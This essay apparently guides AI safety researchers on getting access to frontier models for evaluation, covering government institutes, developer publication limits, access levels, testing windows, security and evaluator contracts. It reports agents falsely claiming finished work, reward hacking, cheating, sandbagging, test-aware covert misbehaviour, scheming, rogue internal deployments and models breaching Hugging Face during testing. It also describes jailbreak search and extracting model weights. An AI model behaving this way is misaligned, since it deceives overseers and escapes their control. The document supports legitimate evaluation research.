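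The centre's mandate is also more commercial and more concerned with national security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is its parent body, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the centre industry's main government contact for testing, under voluntary agreements. The centre is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess foreign competitors' systems, and guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

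The coding-agent study would nevertheless suit its Agent Security team, which assesses "reward hacking", where a system earns a good score without doing the intended task. An agent that reports unfinished work as finished may be doing that. But NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists all six teams as not hiring. A research associateship run through the National Academies, open twice a year, is still a way into the Applied Systems team. Employees must be American citizens.

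More money might bring back the job openings. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants a larger centre, estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year in a minimal form and $84 million to carry out all its assigned tasks. The estimates assume a typical technical salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025, with more for senior people. The administration has asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said at the hearing covered by FedScoop that the centre needs closer to $100 million.

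Funding would not protect the jobs from politics. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director of CAISI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* confirms that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned about three months later. A move from a developer to a government post would normally help a researcher's career, but the Washington Post reported that Burns lost the job because of his time at Anthropic.

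Accounts of the centre's freedom to publish don't quite agree. Transformer dates the administration's ban on publishing model assessments to June 2026, and the Associated Press was still reporting in November that publication had stopped. Yet NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Either the ban took effect a little later or the administration made an exception for a foreign rival's model. Either way, the public no longer gets reports on the American models that matter most to it.

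The centre officially reports to the director of NIST, but two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well. Critics fear that politicians will soften its findings to please the industry, while others think closeness to the president could bring it influence and funds. Britain's institute still publishes even though its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, so closeness to the head of government doesn't by itself silence an institute. But neither institute has the legal independence of a court or a central bank.

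### Inside a developer

Only a developer can offer its researchers the model before release, its internals, and colleagues who trained it. In 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its interpretability team used this access to look for internal representations of the idea that a situation was artificial or a test. According to Anthropic's system card, the model misbehaved somewhat more often when the researchers suppressed some of these representations. Part of its good behaviour had therefore depended on suspecting a test. An outsider with black-box access could have noticed the suspicion when the model wrote it down, but couldn't have suppressed it.

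That kind of access would let our researcher settle whether the coding agent registers its failures, and she would also have the agent's old checkpoints. In return, the company would decide whether she could share her findings.

In 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made it harder for its researchers to publish, according to a Financial Times report that April. Current and former research scientists told the newspaper about a tougher vetting process and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One employee said the company had blocked research that made its Gemini model look worse than its rivals. The employee also described a blocked paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, so the reviewers may have wanted to avoid public quarrels as much as embarrassment. Google said it remained committed to publishing and to the wider research community.

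A six-month delay may remove most of the value of a paper on a current model's faults, because customers and regulators will have made their decisions by then, but it does little harm to a paper on a general method.

Safety researchers at DeepMind could still publish unflattering results about their own work. In March 2025 its interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's activations into recognisable features. The team had tried using them to detect harmful intentions in users' requests, but a linear probe, a much simpler method that checks whether a weighted sum of activations passes a threshold, worked better. The team went further in December, when Neel Nanda and his colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for choosing problems that bear directly on AI safety and measuring progress on concrete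 tasks, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

The team's published experiments give a good scientific reason for the reorganisation, which might otherwise look as if the company had lost patience with basic science. It is hard to see how a product manager would have gained from it. Still, the reorganisation suggests that an interpretability researcher who joins a developer should expect her line of work to change within a year or two, for good reasons or bad.

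### Whether products come first

Some former employees make a stronger claim, that safety teams inside developers are subordinate to product work. This is true only if developers usually favor the product when it and safety research need the same resources or call for opposite decisions. Small safety teams and occasional resignations aren't enough to establish it.

The best-known case concerns computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years. This can mean 20% of that computing power in total, or an average of 5% a year. If OpenAI's computing power had later quadrupled, that yearly amount would have been little more than 1% of the new total.

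The team apparently didn't get even that. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote publicly that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to providing the 20%. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's members across its research groups to integrate safety work better. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted that the company had "a lot more to do".

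Integrating researchers with the teams that build the models is reasonable, since they can influence those teams earlier. But it also removes the separate budget that outsiders could have asked about, so whatever OpenAI intended, nobody outside the company can now check whether the remaining researchers received the promised computing power.

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, left that October with a milder complaint. He wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important. He also thought it was reasonable for a company to set some limits on publishing. His account supports the table's entry on publication better than the claim about products.

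The latest departures are harder to interpret. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whose accounts appear in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. Tomek Korbak said that communicating with METR was his job, and that the only reason he heard for his dismissal was the way he did it. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. Jasmine Wang said she had opened an executive's email by mistake, using access the company had given her for recruiting, and had reported it within minutes.

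The three employees OpenAI dismissed had been pressing the company to keep its models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Understanding AI notes that a company that had punished critics would have a strong incentive to deny it. Employees who had broken the rules would also prefer a nobler explanation for their dismissal.

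A technical decision behind the dispute is better evidence, because nobody denies that OpenAI made it. In an ordinary language model, information passes once through a stack of layers before the model writes each token (a word or part of one). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, sends some of that information back from a later layer to an earlier one, so it can do more computation before writing each token. A model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, while needing less memory. But more of the reasoning then happens inside the layers, where nobody can read it. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's chain of thought.

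Jakub Pachocki, an OpenAI executive, replied that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he also worries about keeping models monitorable. Some of the decrease may come from a more capable model needing to write less down. Still, OpenAI seems to have put the product first in this case, releasing a cheaper, more capable design that somewhat weakened one of its main safety tools.

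The evidence from OpenAI therefore fits the claim, at least for 2023–24 and for Astra's design. The claim should not be extended to every developer, because Anthropic's team was able to examine a model's internals before release, and DeepMind's change of direction looks like a scientific judgement. These two examples do not show that the companies would put safety first in a serious conflict, since neither interpretability project visibly conflicted with a product.

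Departures are also a poor sample, because people who are content with their team's influence rarely post about it and unhappy people may have reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking the loss of shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from those promises, but until then the public could infer almost nothing from a former employee's silence. Resignation counts still mean little unless they are compared with the rate at which engineers on product teams leave.

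Company records would be better evidence because they could show how many processor-hours safety teams requested and received, which papers reviewers delayed or refused, and how often managers released a model over the objections of safety staff. Without those records, an outsider sees mainly the conflicts that ended in a resignation or a leak. Before accepting a job, our researcher could at least ask for a computing budget stated in processor-hours, not as a percentage, and a written deadline by which the company must approve her paper or explain its refusal.

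## Getting access to models and internal data

Outside researchers have to ask a developer for access that its own staff already have. The access they receive determines which claims they can support. Requests can range from use of the product that anyone can buy to the company's private records.

### What each kind of access can establish

Our researcher can give the coding agent 1,000 tasks through the public interface, run the finished programs, and count how often the agent reported success when the program failed. This fairly measures the product customers use, but she learns less from it about what the model could do with fewer restrictions.

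Developers train models to refuse some requests and add separate filters to block dangerous inputs or outputs. In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, examined two checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biology filters switched off but the trained refusals still in place. On a set of nine protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little, although the model sometimes solved part of a task after refusing. A "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, would have given a clearer measure of the model's ability.

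But testers learn little about the finished product from a test without filters. SecureBio couldn't judge how well GPT-5.5 would refuse harmful requests after release, because its figures for the older GPT-5.4 included the filters and those for GPT-5.5 did not. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, therefore recommends that companies test models both with and without filters. The test without them shows how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, and the test with them shows whether the safeguards hold.

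The raw chain of thought can help evaluators tell whether an agent's false report was a mistake or deliberate. If the agent writes that the tests are failing and then reports success, the false report was probably not a mistake. Evaluators also read the reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. METR looked at 81 transcripts with visible reasoning from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and found no such signs. The sample was small, and METR's automated monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier trial, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

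Evaluators also look for cheating, and how they score it can decide the result. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered neither number a robust measurement.

Grey-box access saves runs. Suppose our researcher asks the agent whether its program works, yes or no, and wants to know the probability p of a "yes". If she can only count answers, the standard error after n tries is

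√(p(1 − p)/n)

A researcher who estimates the probability of a particular answer by running the model repeatedly needs 400 runs to get a standard error of 0.02 if the true probability is 0.2. If the developer shows her the probabilities of the next words, she can read the answer's probability from a single run. She needs more runs when the model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning differs from run to run and she has to average over it.

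To find out whether the agent internally represents its own failures, she needs its activations. She would record them just before the agent writes its report, in runs where the program worked and runs where it didn't. Then she would train a linear probe on half the runs and test it on the rest. If the probe can pick out the failed programs even when the agent reports success, the model contains information about the failure. The probe might only be tracking how hard the task was, so she should compare tasks of similar difficulty. She could then strengthen the pattern the probe found and see whether the agent starts to report its failures, which would suggest that the pattern affects its reports.

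None of this works from outputs alone, because different computations can produce the same words, as in the Dallas example. Someone has to run the model and record its intermediate values, but it doesn't have to be the researcher, and the weights can stay on the developer's servers.

She can use old checkpoints to find when the behaviour appeared. If there are 64 of them and the false reports never went away once they began, she can find where they started in six rounds by testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half each time. She might then find the cause in the training data. Perhaps the agent practised on tasks where an automatic checker rewarded any confident report. She could also check whether a benchmark's questions had leaked into the training data. Amin Karbasi, a Cisco executive, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it.

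Deployment logs are the only direct evidence of how often the agent misleads real customers on their own work. They also contain customers' private information, so a company would probably share counts of such cases rather than the conversations themselves. Records of how a company uses its models internally can be as important. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and to non-public information about how the companies used them. METR needed this access, rather than just the released products, to conclude that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

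### Access levels and the European code

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels, each including everything in the previous one.

| Level | Model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, raw chain of thought, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
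| AL2 | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' responses | Methods of internal tests, non-public settings for tools | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, direct access to filters | Make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

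The levels are an attempt to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, but it names three standards that could qualify: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In Charnock and colleagues' reading, these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes "best practice" the minimum. They accept that others may interpret the Code differently.

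Even AL1 would be an improvement for many evaluators, if only because it provides 20 days of access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had received more than 20 days or had tried white-box access on a closed model. Companies had granted several parts of AL2 at various times, including fine-tuning and word probabilities, so it is hard to argue that AL2 is technically infeasible.

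Information is the weakest part of the scheme, because an evaluator often can't check it. In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI replied, among other things, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. METR relied on these answers and said it had not verified them. Such answers are still useful, because a company has more to lose if it gives a false answer in writing than if nobody had asked.

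### The case for looking inside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, by Casper and colleagues, bases its argument partly on the number of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of 20 tokens, and a single one may get round a model's safeguards. A tester with only black-box access has to find such a string by guessing. Access to gradients makes the search far more efficient, because the tester can calculate which small changes to the input would push the model towards the forbidden answer.

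Casper and colleagues point out that a tester who sees only the outputs can't study the parts of a system separately. If a filter blocks an answer, the model behind it may be safe, or it may cause harm if the filter fails. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Developers can't tell from a list of bad outputs what to repair.

White-box attacks can exaggerate a danger, since customers of a closed model cannot edit its activations. But they help estimate the worst case, which matters if the weights might be stolen or if someone might find a way to achieve the same effect without internal access. The more serious limitation is that white-box tools are immature and often give little insight even to researchers studying their own employer's model.

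A newer argument for deeper access is that models can behave differently when they detect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports test-awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for later experimental models. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which ordinary users can't do. Removing passages that mentioned a possible test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages in another set of runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

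Reading the chain of thought may not reveal the problem either. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 0.8% of cases when researchers read what its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote, but in 6.5% when they examined its activations. Probes can raise false alarms, so the 6.5% may be too high. If it is roughly right, someone reading only the reasoning would have missed most of the cases.

Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators need access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune it, and versions in which developers have suppressed the internal signs of test awareness. It also proposes that if a company's own testers used some form of access, its outside testers should get something equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. This is sensible because the company has already built the tools for that access. But a company that does little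 internal testing would have to give outside testers little access.

Apollo's business is testing models, so it would benefit from better access. Its examples also come from developers or from work done with them, so they show that deeper tests are useful but not that outsiders must run them. Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing, since a company's staff know their own systems best. That is true, but a reader who has only the company's word for what those staff found can't verify it.

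Apollo had early access to Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but decided not to give a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw so much test awareness that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time.

### How long evaluators get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing windows that companies and evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the searching, and miclchen checked some of the entries. METR's and SecureBio's own reports confirm the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.5.

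| Model | Evaluator | Window | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days | 12 days for the smaller o1-mini |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | An earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | About 3 weeks | First access 4 weeks before release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks | Warning of a possible bug on day 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days | A one-week window for the American centre |
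| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | A one-week window for the American centre |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 weekdays, over Easter |

All of these windows are shorter than the 20 business days the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days where they used to get weeks. The table doesn't show whether there is a general decline, because many companies don't disclose the window and different evaluators do different work.

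Eight days is enough to run existing tests. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on four sets of biology questions, a refusal test, and two sets of agent tasks. One set has 322 questions about practical virology. The model answered the set at least ten times and scored 52%, better than every human expert who had taken the test. Three biologists also spent about 22 hours talking with the two checkpoints. They found, for example, that the model proposed experiments much like those in a study not yet published.

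SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak the model, so it could not say whether a determined user would get past the refusals. An evaluator with eight days also usually can't design a new test for something unexpected or pay people to attempt the same tasks for comparison. If our researcher's runs take an hour each, she can fit 1,000 into eight days only by keeping about six going at once, day and night. Researchers told Axios that testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limits.

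Evaluators can also lose part of the access window if they need to repeat their tests. METR first received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and another checkpoint on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second checkpoint was final. The next day it heard that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. METR collected nearly all its published results after the warning, so the effective window was much shorter than two weeks.

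A longer testing period just before release would still miss some risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing at that point does not manage them adequately, because a company may already be using the model internally, and thieves may steal it. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wants outside testing during training. That would probably also reduce the pressure of the launch date, but evaluators would be studying a model that keeps changing.

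### Secrets and security

Developers have reason to be careful about access, because even word probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores therefore lies in a space of only h dimensions. Anyone who collects more than h of these lists can calculate h, the width of the model, which companies often keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate version of this method to recover the final matrices of two small OpenAI models through an ordinary interface for under $20. This fell far short of copying either model in full.

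Evaluators can also leak information. Someone who works with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. A helpful-only model would be useful to a criminal who stole an evaluator's login. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models. Testing itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

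The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, assembled a taskforce on these risks. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report the results of three workshops and interviews, which involved 39 experts in all. They list seven dangers:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with it
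- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

They then rate how serious each danger is for six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and assign countermeasures to the developer, the evaluator or both. For example, an evaluator might get only the permissions that one test requires, under a login that expires when the test ends.

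The taskforce also wants developers and evaluators to agree on common names for access levels, adopt shared security standards, and revise both as threats change. This would save them from negotiating each evaluation from scratch. The severity ratings are expert opinion, not counts of incidents, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which supported the project, is one of the companies that would have to open its models.

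Several arrangements could let an evaluator study a model without taking a copy of it. The developer can run the evaluator's code on its own servers and return only the results, much as NDIF does with open-weight models, or invite evaluators to its offices. For training runs, Apollo Research suggests that an outsider inspect the sensitive material and report only the conclusion. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue for evaluations that go deeper than black-box tests and examine how to secure them when evaluators work remotely.

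Secrecy matters to evaluators too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions and trains on them. METR got access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's visible reasoning, but without "zero data retention", an assurance that OpenAI would not keep what METR sent. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep each side's data from the other, might solve this, but Charnock and colleagues consider them currently too cumbersome for routine use on large models.

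Security is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's machines and to vet the people who work with them, but a weak reason to refuse activations to a vetted evaluator working in the developer's office. Short access periods probably have more to do with the launch schedule than with security, since a 20-day login is only slightly riskier than an eight-day one.

### What open-weight models can replace

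A researcher can study an open-weight coding agent without arranging access with its developer. She can remove its safeguards, fine-tune it, read its activations, and take as long as she likes, and other researchers can repeat her work on exactly the same file. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three reports from 2025, produced without company involvement, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

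Model weights usually come without the training data, earlier checkpoints or deployment logs. One exception is Pythia, a set of models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023 with 154 checkpoints each and the training data in its original order, so that researchers could follow how abilities develop. But these models are small and old, and could not do the work of a modern coding agent.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The two estimates are related because most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Both cover only released models, so the gap to the models developers use internally is larger.

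Open models' lag of three to seven months behind the frontier does little harm to research on methods, because a probe that detects false reports in an open model is a good candidate for use on a closed one. But a study that takes a year will describe a model well over a year behind the frontier by the time it appears. The rate of false reports it measures may not apply to closed models at all, since that rate depends on how each company trained its agent.

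### Researchers without an invitation

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies share unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Most researchers never get early access and can test closed models only as customers, under terms of service written mainly to prevent misuse. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, which researchers must do to test them.

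Companies can enforce such terms by closing accounts. Around the end of 2023, the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would reproduce scenes from well-known films. Midjourney banned him, then banned him again when he opened a new account. The company's automatic systems may also be unable to tell a researcher from an attacker, since both send the same prompts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend those people's accounts. Many companies already give computer-security researchers similar protection.

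One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The proposal partly addresses this by allowing companies to let universities or other trusted bodies select researchers and vouch for them in advance. Another option is an appeal process for suspensions in which the company must give its reasons. Under either option, a company could still block an attack in progress. A harder problem is deciding what counts as good faith when a researcher's findings embarrass the company, and an outside body seems a better judge of that than the company.

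Researchers have also asked the US government for an exemption from the law against breaking digital locks, so that they could test AI systems for bias and other flaws. The Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, saying that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not the law. Access therefore remains largely up to the companies unless legislators require them to provide it.

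OpenAI and Anthropic also run programmes that give outside researchers free use of their models. Longpre and colleagues consider such programmes a poor substitute for a safe harbour, because the company chooses who takes part and the funding is small. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 in credits. At a hypothetical but plausible price of $10 per attempt at a programming task, that would cover 100 attempts, while eight attempts at each of METR's 170 tasks would cost $13,600.

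The basic coding-agent study would probably not need a safe harbour, since asking an agent to write programs breaks no rules. Our researcher would need one if she also tested whether hidden instructions in a file could make the agent lie about its work. An automatic filter might flag her as an attacker and close her account halfway through the study.

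## Agreeing terms with the company being studied

Suppose the developer of the coding agent agrees to give our researcher access. Before she sees anything, its lawyers send her a contract covering what she may examine, whom she may talk to and what she may publish. Most clauses protect something legitimate, such as a trade secret or an employee's privacy. Several can also distort her results, even if nobody at the company asks her to change a number.

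Anthropic and OpenAI both reached agreements with outside evaluators in autumn 2026, and the parties have made many of the terms public.

### Scope, staff and pay

A scope clause defines the questions an evaluator will try to answer and the material she will use. It spares the company an endless search through its systems and gives the evaluator an assignment specific enough to finish. It also limits which problems she can find. If the company lets our researcher test only short programming tasks, she might correctly report that the agent misstates its results in 1% of attempts, while customers who give it long tasks see a rate of 10%.

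Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising an assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator then tries to verify or falsify. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI follows this pattern. According to the announcements quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will test four claims about whether models subvert their developers' controls:

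- Training did not give the models an incentive to do it.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each of these could turn out to be false, so Apollo should have something definite to report. But this approach may miss dangers the developer has made no claim about.

METR's work at OpenAI is instead limited to one training run. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, and would set its own priorities within that run. The largest run is a sensible place to look for new dangers, but METR won't learn from it whether a smaller run went wrong.

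The next clause lets the company approve the evaluator's staff. A company has good reason to check people before showing them its source code. But if it can reject anyone, it can reject the person most likely to find fault, and an evaluator who expects that may never propose a known critic. Evaluators could publish how many people a company rejected and the general reasons, without naming them.

Conflicts of interest are common because the field is small and people move between developers and evaluators. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient with a company they hope to join, and may be too harsh on one they left angrily. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which usually bar people from moving between developer and evaluator for a set time.

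Such rules can address shares and job offers more easily than an evaluator's pride in its earlier work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI, including tests of training meant to stop models from scheming, or covertly working against their developers. Apollo therefore knows OpenAI's methods unusually well, but may find it awkward to discover a serious problem that its earlier tests missed.

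METR refuses payment from developers, while Accenture accepts it. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and workspace. Goodfire will use its own interpretability platform to help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

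An unpaid evaluator can still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company it studies. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after its current review, according to Reuters. A fixed fee, payable whatever the result, might create less dependence than unpaid work that the company can extend as a reward.

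If the company provides the computing, it influences how precise the result can be. With 1,000 clean runs, our researcher could rule out false-report rates above about 3 in 1,000, but with 100 she could rule out only rates above about 3 in 100. She should ask for the contract to specify the number of runs, since "adequate resources" could mean 100 or 1,000.

### Talking to employees

Employees know things that nobody has written down. An engineer might tell our researcher that the false reports began after a change to the agent's reward, which could save her weeks of searching through checkpoints. A company has some reason to control these conversations, because employees can reveal secrets by accident or speculate about work they don't understand.

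Apollo may talk freely only to OpenAI employees the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

Even a fair list of contacts can miss a problem. Suppose 5 people in a team of 100 know about a serious fault and the company approves 10 people at random. The chance that at least one of the 10 knows about it is

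1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 42%

The evaluator would have a 42% chance of meeting someone who knew about the fault. The company could raise that chance well above 42% by choosing the 10 people for their expertise, or reduce it to zero if it wanted to hide the fault. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help most with faults that managers would rather not discuss.

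Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from gossip and OpenAI from an employee's mistake, but it also makes undocumented facts hard to publish. If an engineer told our researcher that managers had known about the false reports for months, the researcher would need the company's confirmation or an old message that proved it. Under Apollo's terms, she could at least tell readers that the company had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited her conclusions.

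### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before announcing its assessors, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who had pressed it to keep its models' reasoning readable. The dispute is partly about what employees may tell an evaluator, so it matters for any agreement between an evaluator and the company being studied.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In posts reproduced by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI gave him no details of what he had supposedly told METR and put nothing in writing. He believed the company had really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni took the complaint that he spoke too much to outside organisations as an accusation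 of leaking intellectual property. He denied ever doing so, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account, telling the Wall Street Journal that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside organisation. Mowshowitz quotes the Journal's report in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On 9 October, after the three had published an open letter, OpenAI said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that their letter did not mention. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach and said it generally keeps employment matters private.

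Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to give an evaluator information may well break a rule about confidential information, especially if the rule is vague or the investigation is urgent. OpenAI could resolve some of the doubt by giving each of the three a written explanation that they were free to publish. This would respect their privacy, and outsiders would also learn something if any of them refused to publish it.

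The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whichever account is right. The three wrote in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell METR now have a strong reason to tell it less, and an evaluator can't easily detect when people are holding back. An agreement could reduce this fear by listing what employees may share, naming someone to answer questions about borderline cases, and promising not to punish employees who follow that person's advice.

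Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four assessors it announced on 16 November. METR's assignment was narrower than the one it had proposed, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

### Redaction and the right to publish

A redaction clause lets the company remove confidential information from the evaluator's report. Without one, few developers would show outsiders their training methods, because competitors could read about them in the report.

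Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. That is a fair criticism of their access, but it doesn't mean OpenAI can veto unfavourable findings. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Similarly, Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions under its terms with METR, but it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices.

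Losing the evidence can still badly weaken a conclusion, because a company that has removed the rate and the examples can reply that the evaluator has shown no proof. The ban on removing material merely because it is unfavourable will also be hard to enforce, because an embarrassing figure is often confidential too, so the company will usually have a second reason to remove it. Reuters cites a person familiar with past negotiations who described the same difficulty, saying that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may be relevant to judging a model's risks.

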